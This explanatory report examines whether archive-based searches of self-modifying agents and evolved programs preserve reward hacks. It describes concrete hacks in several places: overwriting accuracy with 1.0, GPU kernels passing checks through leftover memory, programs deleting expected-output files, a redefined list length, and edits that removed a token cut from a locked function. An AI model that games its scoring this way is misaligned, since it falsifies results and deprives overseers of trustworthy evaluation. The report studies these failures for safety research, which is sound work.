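# Do open-ended archives of self-modifying agents preserve reward hacks?

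## What is an archive of self-modifying agents, and what would it mean to preserve a hack?

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that rewrites the program it runs on. Most current examples combine a large language model, which its developers trained beforehand and which stays fixed, with ordinary software around it. This software includes the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, its memory, and the control logic that determines what happens next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) surveys the field in these terms and treats work on the model and work on the surrounding software as separate lines of research. The systems discussed here change only the software, or agent code. Agent code consists of text files, so a model that can program can edit it, and a researcher can copy, compare and store every version.

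An archive stores past versions of an agent, and a search picks parents from it to produce new versions. Each version is called a variant, and its lineage is the chain of parents going back to the first agent. If a variant raises its score by cheating the test, the archive may keep the cheat, and later variants may build on it. Whether that happens depends on how the search works and on what "keep" means.

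### From proof to testing

The Gödel machine is a well-known theoretical design for a program that improves itself by rewriting its own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes how the program may rewrite any part of itself, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. A searcher inside the program generates candidate rewrites, each paired with a proof. The proof must show that making the rewrite now yields more utility than keeping the current code, which might still find a better rewrite later. Once the searcher finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too.

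A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take more time or memory than it has. For an agent built on a language model, that rules out nearly every improvement. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool for running tests, which may help or confuse an agent depending on the model's training and the task. Because nobody can derive that effect from axioms, they let agents make the change and measured the result on programming tasks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also start from the difficulty of proving anything about systems that people judge by noisy observation, but they stay closer to the original Gödel machine. Their method requires a statistical certificate for each change and, under stated assumptions, bounds the probability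 of ever accepting one that does not help.

Requiring a proof before each rewrite would not by itself have prevented cheating. Schmidhuber's typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward signals, so a rewrite that provably increased that sum would qualify however it did so. Testing adds more ways to cheat, because a variant can also benefit from errors in how the test is run or how the result is recorded. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer systems as replacing a search for proofs with a search through an archive guided by observed scores, and it lists reward hacking among the risks of keeping the scoring criterion fixed.

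### The loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest example of the general design. It starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then goes as follows.

1. A selection procedure picks parents from the archive, favouring variants that score well and have few working children so far.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed, chooses one general improvement, and writes it up as a feature request.
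3. The parent implements the request in its own codebase. The result is a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks, and the share it solves becomes its score.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the search discards it.

Over eighty rounds of this, the best score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. The edits behind such gains are mostly mundane. One edit let a variant replace a particular string in a file, whereas its ancestors had overwritten the whole file. Others had the agent attempt a task several times and use a model to choose among the attempts.

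Step 5 matters most here. It checks that a child functions and can keep modifying itself, and a variant that cheats on its tasks can pass that check as easily as an honest one. The agents cannot edit the procedures that select parents and maintain the archive, so a cheat can influence those procedures only through their inputs, mainly the score.

### What the search keeps

Designs differ in which variants they keep available. Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison version with no real archive, in which each new working agent replaced the previous one. A cheat in this version passes to every later variant until an edit happens to remove it, and there is no clean copy to go back to.

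Another option is to build only on the best agent so far. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) store every past agent with its results, but let only the top scorer make the next edit. Benchmark performance counts for half of the score, and cost and running time for a quarter each, so a shortcut that skips the work could improve all three. If an agent that cheats gets the top score, it becomes the sole parent until another agent beats it. A cheating agent that scores lower has no children, but it may still have some influence, because the editing agent is instructed to look through the archive for ideas.

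The Darwin Gödel Machine has an open-ended archive. It keeps every variant that still works, and nearly all of them retain some chance of becoming a parent. A low-scoring variant that cheats can therefore have descendants, which it could not in a search that builds only on the best variant. Recovery also depends on the archive, because it keeps related variants that don't cheat and the search can return to them.

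### Reward hacks and tampering

The evaluator is everything that turns a variant's behaviour into a score: the tasks, the tests, the logs and the scoring code. What the evaluator is supposed to estimate can be written down precisely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, define the utility of an agent *a* as

U(a) = E[r(a, τ)],

the expected value, over tasks τ drawn from some distribution, of an outcome r that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nobody observes U directly. The search sees a recorded score from a limited number of tasks and acts on that. If r stands for real success, a reward hack is a change that raises the recorded score without raising U.

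*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives an example in which an agent makes a long list of edits to its code, most of them harmless. Two of the edited lines replace the overall accuracy with the fixed value 1.0 just before the program saves the result to disk. The modified agent solves exactly as many tasks as before, but any procedure that reads its accuracy from the saved file will get a perfect score.

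That edit is also a case of tampering, which is a change that corrupts how variants are run, scored, recorded, selected or passed on to later rounds. Wang and his co-authors label each case by comparing the code before and after the change, regardless of what the model intended or whether the variant benefited. An auditor therefore does not have to guess at motives, and tampering need not be a reward hack. For example, an edit that files one variant's results under another's name corrupts the record even if both scores stay the same.

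An agent can also raise its score without improving its ability or changing the scoring software, for example by copying the answers to known test tasks into its own code. Zhang and colleagues had reason to look for this, since the model that proposed improvements in their system could see the benchmark's private tests. They inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions, though a separate experiment on hallucinated tool use did produce a hack.

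### A warning about the word "harness"

Much of this literature uses "harness" in two senses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent harness as the system that lets a model act as an agent, and an evaluation harness as the infrastructure that runs tests and grades the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, distinguishes the two by what they wrap, which is a model in the first case and an agent in the second. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the evaluation sense to the test harness of software engineering, which predates language models. Wang, Zhang and Shao use the word more broadly, for all the machinery of self-improvement from running a variant to passing it on.

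"The agent rewrote its harness" describes the intended operation of these systems if "harness" means the agent code, but a serious breach if it means the grading software. In this report, "agent code" means the editable software around the model, and "evaluator" means the software and tasks that produce the score, whatever word the original paper used.

### Four senses of "preserve"

To say that an archive preserves a hack could mean any of four things, and they call for different evidence.

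| Sense | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The hacked variant is still in the archive | Its saved code, and grounds for calling the edit a hack |
| Eligibility | The search can still choose it as a parent | The selection rule and the recorded score, or a log of the choice |
| Inheritance | Its descendants carry the edit | Parent links, plus the code of each descendant |
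| Recombination | A variant joins the edit to changes from another lineage | A record of what each edit drew on, plus code from both lineages |

Storage is the weakest claim, and it is close to automatic in a system that keeps everything that works. It is not obviously bad. "Darwin Gödel Machine" lists the archive among its safeguards because it leaves a trail of changes for people to review. Showing that a stored edit is a hack is harder. For the overwritten accuracy, reading two lines of code is enough. For subtler cases, an investigator may need a held-out evaluation, which is a score on tasks that played no part in the search.

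An archive can store a variant without letting it become a parent. The Darwin Gödel Machine draws parents only from variants that score below perfect, presumably because a perfect scorer has nothing left to fix. A variant that falsified its score as 1.0 would therefore stay in the archive but have no further children, whereas one that falsified it as 0.95 would be among the most likely parents.

Serving as a parent is also different from being the variant that the system finally uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied the two roles separately. The failures they studied were authorization errors, not reward hacks. To save time, a program would store a permission decision and reuse it, which became unsafe once the permission rules changed. Using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for sampling parents and updating the archive, they found that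 unsafe programs stayed selected because of old scores in 22 of 48 runs, although every affected archive also held a correct program. Ranking the same archives by current tests picked programs that were fully correct on those tests. In another set of 72 runs, they required parents to pass the current tests but let old results decide which program ran, and 22 runs still ended with an unsafe program in use. When they instead applied the requirement to the program in use and not to the parents, no run ended with a program that was unsafe on the same tests, though some unsafe programs still served as parents. So finding a safe variant in the archive doesn't show that the search uses it, and a safe final program may still have unsafe parents.

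A hack in an ancestor does not prove that its descendants inherited it, since any later edit may have deleted the offending lines. Wang and colleagues therefore follow parent links back from the best agent and count the problems that remain active along its lineage. This method depends on good records. For ADAS, one of the systems they audited, they could not rebuild a lineage from the published data and could give only an average number of findings per round.

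Counting the variants that contain a hack is not enough to show that the archive preserved it. The same language model, given the same evaluator, might produce the same trick independently in unrelated branches, which would look like inheritance unless one checked the parent links. An edit can also survive as dead code that no longer affects anything. The direct check is to remove the edit from the descendant, score it again, and see whether the score drops.

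Recombination is the hardest of the four to trace, because the record may list only one parent. Liu and colleagues built a system in which an agent that fails a task receives the log of an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. The failing agent works out what the other did differently and adapts it to its own code. The agents exchange no source files, and the archive records the child under only one lineage. To find a transferred hack, someone would have to know which log the editing agent saw, and then find the hack in the child but not in its recorded parent. The agent that supplied the log may not have any children. When only one of the two agents has solved the task, it serves as the model for the other, so an agent that had faked its success would be imitated.

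## Why do these systems keep weak variants?

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps variants that still work, even when they score worse than their parents. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, a field in which programs search for good designs by repeatedly copying, altering and testing candidates. Researchers in this field found that a search that always favors the highest-scoring candidates can stop improving, and that low-scoring candidates sometimes lead to better ones.

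### When the score points the wrong way

A problem is deceptive if raising the score leads the search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder as a person tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, the person must first push their fingers together. A search that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject that move. Candidates like this are called stepping stones because they may score poorly themselves, but something better can be built from them.

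Lehman and Stanley tested the idea on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors that detected nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks and selected which ones reproduced. In the ordinary version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. The mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal, and in the harder maze a robot had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach it.

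When choosing parents, the alternative version favoured robots that finished where few others had, and ignored the goal. A third version chose parents at random. Each version had 40 runs per maze.

| What selection favoured | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

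On the medium maze, following the score worked but took about three times as many trials, an average of 56,334 compared with 18,274. On the hard maze, following the score did no better than choosing at random.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley call their alternative novelty search. It needs a description of each candidate's behaviour and a way to measure how much two behaviours differ. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

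ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was simply its final position, and dist was the squared distance between two final positions. A large ρ means that few robots have finished nearby. The algorithm uses ρ in place of the score when it chooses parents, and checks the goal only to know when to stop.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they first appeared. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, this one mainly records where the search has been, so that the search doesn't keep going back, and the parents come from the current population. The archive doesn't have to keep its entries permanently. When Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, all 40 runs still solved the hard maze, with no significant loss of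 speed.

The choice of behaviour description can greatly affect the search. In one test Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its score, and the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be equally far from the goal, and so score the same, though only one may be on a route that leads there. A search that compares only scores treats the second robot as a repeat of the first. Recording positions less precisely did much less harm. When they used a grid of only sixteen squares and counted all robots in a square as identical, the search took about three times as long but still found solutions.

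In a large space of behaviours, novelty search can also go on producing new outcomes forever, few of them relevant to the task, as *Scaling MAP-Elites to Deep Neuroevolution* (2020) points out. Lehman and Stanley saw this when they removed two outer walls from the hard maze. Robots could wander into the empty space outside, where every new stopping place counted as novel, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Search that followed the score did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

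### MAP-Elites

One response is to keep the score but limit which candidates compete with each other. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an algorithm that does this, MAP-Elites. In one example, the aim is to find fast robots of many different builds.

1. The user chooses a performance measure, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. The user then divides the range of each feature into intervals, which gives a grid of cells.
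2. The algorithm generates some random candidates, measures their performance and features, and puts each one in the matching cell. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps the best.
3. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the candidate there, sometimes mixing in parts of another candidate.
4. It measures the new candidate's performance and features to find the cell where it belongs.
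5. If that cell is empty, or the newcomer performs better than the occupant, the newcomer takes the cell and the algorithm discards any previous occupant. Otherwise it discards the newcomer.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it runs out of time or meets some other stopping rule.

A slow, heavy robot therefore keeps its place until the search finds a faster robot of similar height and weight. It is also as likely to become a parent as the fastest robot on the grid, because step 3 does not depend on performance. Its descendants may belong in other cells, so the search can pass through low-scoring regions.

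Researchers now use MAP-Elites with language models doing the editing. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) had models write programs that fight each other in simulated computer memory. They sorted the programs by two features, one measuring how much of the memory a program touched and the other combining its length with how long it survived. Mouret's page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* also lists AlphaEvolve, Google's system for discovering mathematical results, as using MAP-Elites.

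MAP-Elites and the Darwin Gödel Machine both keep weak variants, but a reward hack would affect them differently. In MAP-Elites, a variant with an inflated score can replace an accurately scored one in its cell, which deletes the accurately scored one. If the false score is the highest possible, no later variant can beat it, so the hack stays in that cell for the rest of the search unless someone rescores it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, variants don't compete for space, so the accurately scored version stays in the archive alongside the hack.

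### The evidence from the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions to find out which parts of their design mattered. They used two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The first agent solved 20.0% of SWE-bench tasks and 14.0% of Polyglot tasks. The table shows the results after 80 iterations.

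| Version | Which variant becomes a parent | Which agent makes the edit | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Almost any in the archive | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the best | The top scorer | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed modifier | Almost any in the archive | The first agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest only | The newest working one | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

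The "latest only" version made almost no progress, but this is little evidence about the value of keeping weak variants, because that version throws away strong ones too and one bad edit damages everything that follows. The full system, which lets lower scorers become parents, scored about 10 points higher than "always the best" on SWE-bench and 8 points higher on Polyglot. The fixed-modifier version kept an open archive but had the first agent make every edit, and it did about as well as "always the best". Letting agents improve their own ability to edit therefore seems to have mattered about as much as keeping weak variants.

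In the winning lineage on SWE-bench, the new agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, yet the search continued from them and eventually produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A search that always builds on the best variant would have abandoned this lineage at iteration 4, because an agent that scores below its parent can't be the top scorer.

The dips may not have been necessary. Zhang and colleagues picked this lineage because it won, and another route without dips might have done as well. The scores are also noisy, because the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Some of the drop at iteration 4 or 56 may have been bad luck. If so, the archive helped by keeping a good variant that had scored too low, which is useful but isn't the same as reaching a better agent through a worse one.

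The main weakness of the comparison is the small number of runs. Zhang and colleagues report only one run of the full system on SWE-bench, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. They repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. That is well above the 30.0% for "always the best", so the full system's result there probably wasn't a fluke. However, they report no repeat runs for the restricted versions, so we don't know how much those results vary. Spending was also unequal, since the fixed-modifier and latest-only versions cost about $10,000 each on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full system for the same number of iterations.

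*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with more runs, five for each version of the system. Agents could now also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. The tasks included predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing reward functions for a simulated robot. With the archive, the median test scores were 0.710 on the paper task and 0.372 on the robot task. When each new agent replaced the last, they were 0.0 and 0.116, and both differences were statistically significant. This is good evidence that being able to return to earlier variants helps, but it doesn't show that the weak ones are worth keeping, because no version always built on the best agent.

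### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

Other comparisons suggest a smaller benefit. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists results on 60 SWE-bench tasks, where the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which builds only on its top scorer, solved 50.0%, a difference of two tasks. This 3.3-point gap is much smaller than the 10-point gap in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, though this isn't a clean test either, because the two systems differ in more than their choice of parents.

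A search can also get quite far without long lineages. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) generated 96 edits, none more than two steps from the starting agent, and picked the one with the best score. They compared this method with a search that kept a tree of variants and used the selection rule of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. That rule judges a variant partly by its descendants. The table gives average results on held-out tasks over twelve runs. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

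| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Best of 96 edits | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% |

The tree search scored higher every time, but by only 1.4 to 3.4 points, and it used more test runs. Results also varied by several points from run to run. So on these tasks, a good part of the improvement was within two edits of the starting agent and didn't require a long chain of stepping stones.

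Searches with archives have continued to improve. Liu and colleagues used one to raise an agent built on a newer model from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, far above the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores. But they were comparing better ways of making edits, so their results don't show how much keeping weak variants helped.

A more basic objection is that a search can solve deceptive problems without measuring diversity at all. In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) split a single score into many smaller ones. In a maze, for example, they divided the floor into regions and scored each robot separately on its progress in each region. They chose each parent by lexicase selection, which puts the scores in a new random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first score, then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on.

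Boldi and colleagues found that lexicase selection, given enough separate scores, beat MAP-Elites on a deceptive maze and on the knight's tour, a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square exactly once. They ran each method ten times with the same number of evaluations. Lexicase selection searched using only a fixed-size population, and they kept an archive just to report the results. With a single overall score, lexicase selection failed to solve the maze. Methods like MAP-Elites generally explored better on problems that weren't deceptive.

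These results are evidence against the idea that a search must keep everything or measure how different its variants are, but not against keeping variants with low overall scores, which lexicase selection also does. A robot that does badly overall but best in one region will become a parent whenever that region comes first in the random order. Similarly, a variant with a reward hack that works on only one test would become a parent whenever that test comes first, provided it alone has the top score on that test.

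### Why the same rule protects harmful variants

A variant may score poorly because it is halfway to a useful new tool or because its last edit damaged the code that records its results, and the score alone doesn't show which. The Darwin Gödel Machine treats both kinds the same way as long as they can still edit code. A rule that removed every variant scoring below its parent would eliminate the damaged variants, but it would also have ended the winning SWE-bench lineage at iteration 4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations if the benchmark doesn't measure safety. Darzi and colleagues concede that their search can keep a lineage that the checker later rejects.

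Keeping low-scoring variants can also help a search get rid of a hack. Suppose a variant has inflated its score, and one of its children happens to delete the code responsible. The child's score will probably fall, as in the dips described above. A search that always builds on the highest-scoring variant would pass over the repaired child, but an open archive can keep that child and build on it later.

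Rewarding novelty brings a different problem. If no earlier variant has behaved the same way, an exploit will be far from its nearest neighbours and novelty search will favour it, just as it favoured robots that wandered out of the maze. The reward shrinks as similar variants accumulate, so novelty search favours the first example of an exploit more than its copies, whereas selection by score keeps favouring copies for as long as they score well. In MAP-Elites, an exploit with unusual features may get a cell to itself and stay there even with a low score.

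How much a search that rewards novelty favours reward hacks depends on what its description of behaviour includes. If the description records only which tests a variant passes, a cheat that passes the same tests as an honest variant gets no credit for novelty. Adding the files each variant opened and the commands it ran would make the cheat easier for a reviewer to spot, but the search would then favour it because its recorded behaviour would differ from the honest variant's. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this particular problem because it doesn't compare behaviour. Its "novelty bonus" depends only on how few working children a variant has, so an exploit gets no extra credit for being unusual.

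## What have evolved programs shown about exploits that survive?

Researchers have seen evolved programs exploit flaws in their tests since at least the 1990s, and some recorded what happened to the exploits afterward. These programs repair a bug, run a calculation on a graphics chip or search for a mathematical object. They are simpler than self-modifying agents and do not rewrite the system that edits and selects them. The cases can therefore show how an exploit arises and whether selection keeps it, but not what happens when an exploit changes how later variants are made.

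Most of the published accounts show that an exploit arose, but they don't include the parent links and descendants' code needed to tell whether later programs inherited it.

### Deleted files and organisms that played dead

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. The anecdotes were selected for their surprising results, so they can't show how often exploits occur.

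In one story about automated program repair, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to alter a buggy program to try to make it pass a set of tests. The score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted those files when it ran, which caused the scoring code to give full marks to that program and all its peers.

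The perfect scores spread because all the programs depended on the same files, so their spread isn't evidence that the deletion code spread too. Other programs could benefit without having that code or being related to the program that did. The exploit may have existed in a single program, but anyone who counted perfect scores would have concluded that it had taken over the population.

Selection would also have stopped working across the whole population. Lehman and colleagues cite *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (Schulte, Forrest and Weimer, 2010) for this episode. That paper doesn't mention the deletion, but it describes a typical setup, with populations of 40 programs and each parent chosen as the best of a group of three. If all three have perfect scores, the choice between them is arbitrary, and a program that really fixes the bug has no advantage.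 Schulte and colleagues ran their programs in a virtual machine to protect the host computer, but this doesn't protect files that are inside the virtual machine with the program.

Other exploits from program repair were part of the program's own code, so offspring could inherit them. One sorting program always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, some programs slept forever, since sleeping uses none. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the scoring function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually ended all the repair exploits, including the deletion.

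The best evidence of inheritance comes from digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for resources. To study how they cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to not copy at all when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied quickly outside it.

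Ofria changed the test so that its inputs varied randomly, as they did in the main environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. Certain tasks let an organism run its code faster, and organisms then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any organism that would otherwise have copied faster than its ancestors.

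Organisms almost certainly inherited these tricks, because they reproduce by copying their own code, and one unusual organism could not have kept a whole population's copying rates rising. Lehman and colleagues don't say how many organisms carried each trick, or whether it arose once or several times. The test helped the tricks spread by removing the fast copiers it could detect, which left the undetected ones with less competition.

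In other experiments too, fixing one loophole exposed another. Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then scored them by the height of whichever block had started closest to the ground. This produced top-heavy poles that toppled over and swung their bottom block into the air.

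A trait can also survive because it shares code with something useful. In an experiment with Aevol, a simulator of evolving genomes, researchers set a low fitness penalty for secreting a molecule that helped neighbouring organisms, and later raised it. Most populations quickly lost the secretion genes. Some kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population. The secretion genes in those populations often overlapped with essential metabolic genes, so a mutation that disabled one was likely to disable the other. Secretion was cooperation and not an exploit, but a reward hack could persist for the same reason. If useful code depends on the function that contains the hack, a variant that loses the function will lose real ability along with the false part of its score.

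### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write and improve GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. The models translated each operation into a kernel, then produced faster versions over repeated rounds, building on earlier kernels stored in an archive. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Lange's original report (2025) came with a dataset of all the kernels the system had found.

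Outsiders then failed to reproduce the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and noticed that they had bypassed the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana acknowledged that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and that this let it avoid the check in a number of cases.

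*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes an exploit of this type. The lab maintains KernelBench, the set of tasks on which Sakana had tested its system. In the lab's example, the kernel does nothing, so it runs very fast. It passes because the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds the right answer from an earlier calculation.

Sakana's researchers later built robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel under several conditions. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) also ran a new version of their system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the more than 80 tasks they considered contaminated.

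We can't tell from that drop how many kernels cheated, because most of the tasks were excluded because the PyTorch code used for comparison was inefficient. Lange and colleagues present two kernels as examples of cheating. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix 51 times faster than the PyTorch code, which wastes effort on the zeros. The other is 124 times faster on a task that applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, to a list of only one number. The answer is always 1, so the kernel writes 1 into the calculation. Both appear to give correct answers to badly designed tasks. The exploit of February 2025 was more serious, since it could give a high score to a kernel that computed nothing.

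Could a cheating kernel have influenced later ones? In the later version of the system, the archive works as follows.

1. The system takes the kernels in the archive that passed the correctness check and picks up to five as examples.
2. It shows them to a language model in order from slowest to fastest, so that the model can infer what made the later ones faster.
3. The models write eight new kernels, and other models predict which of them are likely to be correct.
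4. The system tests the best four on a real GPU and adds them to the archive with their results.

A kernel that fooled the correctness check could therefore become an example. If its false speedup were large enough, it would come last in the list, the prominent place given to the fastest kernel. Lange and colleagues found that showing five examples sorted this way tended to give more consistent improvement than showing only the best kernel or ten random ones.

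This shows that cheating kernels could have influenced later ones, but not that any later kernel inherited a cheat. Lange and colleagues don't trace which examples led to which kernels. Tracing would be difficult even with full logs, because a kernel written from five examples has no single parent. Stanford's researchers also list the do-nothing kernel as a common pattern they have seen, so several of them in one archive could have arisen independently.

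### What AlphaEvolve's users saw

Google's AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function that scores its programs. The user provides that function, along with a description of the problem and a starting program. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Reward hacking was still a frequent problem.

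One mathematician described a program that had created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length." This is possible because Python finds an object's length by running a method that belongs to the object, and a program can define that method to return any number. If the evaluation function relies on that number, the program can inflate its score without changing the scoring code.

Before each search began, a critique agent in AlphaEvolve's interface checked the experiment's setup for loopholes that the developers had seen before, so it could not warn about new ones. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common hacks, but others still emerged during the runs. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

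Users typically ran a short experiment, watched the results, and started again with a modified version. Restarting from the original program removes a hack completely, because the new search has none of the old variants, but it also discards any real progress. Users could also take a promising program from one experiment and build on it in another. If that program contained a hack that the new evaluation function missed, the new search would start with the hack already present.

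Bäuerle and colleagues relied on interviews, messages and usage records. They don't count the hacks or report whether cheating programs had cheating descendants, although the interface displayed the evolutionary tree. A single experiment could produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Users mostly judged progress from score charts and pictures of the mathematical objects the programs produced, so they were more likely to catch a hack if it made the picture look wrong.

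### A hack that replaced an honest program

The most detailed record comes from a study of memory use in language models. As a model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token, or piece of text, to avoid recomputing them. For long prompts, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which entries to discard.

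*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to search for better eviction policies. Each candidate had one function that scored the tokens and another that selected which to keep. The evaluator measured how well a model answered questions about a long text after the candidate had discarded most of the cache. A model generally does best with the whole cache, so the evaluator's score is meaningful only if candidates discard as much as they are supposed to.

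The selection function sorted the token positions so that the k highest-scoring ones came last, then cut off the rest of the list. In two of four runs of 500 iterations each, an edit removed the cut, so the function returned every position. These programs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with its full cache. Poudel and colleagues thought the scores were suspiciously close and found that the programs were discarding nothing. With the cut restored and 88% of the cache discarded, one program scored 68.2 and the other 27.0.

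The hack had hidden a large difference in quality. A program that keeps every token gets the same score however it ranks them, so selection can no longer favour good rankings over bad ones. The two runs also had separate archives, so neither program could have inherited the edit from the other, and the same language model had made the same mistake in both runs after starting from the same program.

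The next case came from a run of 1,500 iterations divided among 12 islands, which are separate populations that occasionally exchange some of their best programs. This time, comments in the starting program marked the selection function as locked, and the language model was supposed to edit only the scoring function. The table compares the leading programs at iterations 1073 and 1264.

| | Iteration 1073 | Iteration 1264 |
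|---|---|---|
| Score on the first, smaller test | 90.51 | 96.06 |
| Score on the second, larger test | 90.70 | 95.61 |
| Selection function | Intact | Rewritten without the cut |
| Share of tokens kept | About 17%, as required | All |
| Outcome in the search | Lost its place | Became the best program |
| Outcome in the paper | The reported result | An example of reward hacking |

The program without the exploit ranked tokens by the same three signals as FRC, the best policy in the paper, and scored within about half a point of FRC. The program that replaced it didn't compress anything, so it scored as well as a model with no compression.

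Poudel and colleagues describe the hacks in the shorter and longer runs as structurally different, though both remove the same cut. The difference is that the language model was allowed to edit the selection function in the shorter runs but not in the longer one. But OpenEvolve accepted edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt didn't tell the model that some parts were off limits. The model was fairly small and ran without step-by-step reasoning, so there is little reason to think it deliberately broke a rule. Early in the longer run, it also made another edit outside the permitted area, reducing a data structure from 22 fields to 5, apparently without producing a high score.

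The second unenforced rule required programs to return the right number of tokens. The paper is inconsistent about whether this was checked in the 1,500-iteration run. One appendix lists an exact-length check among that run's rules, but such a check would have rejected the program from iteration 1264. Another appendix attributes the hack to the lack of such a check. The paper also describes this run as older than the shorter ones, so the check may have been added later.

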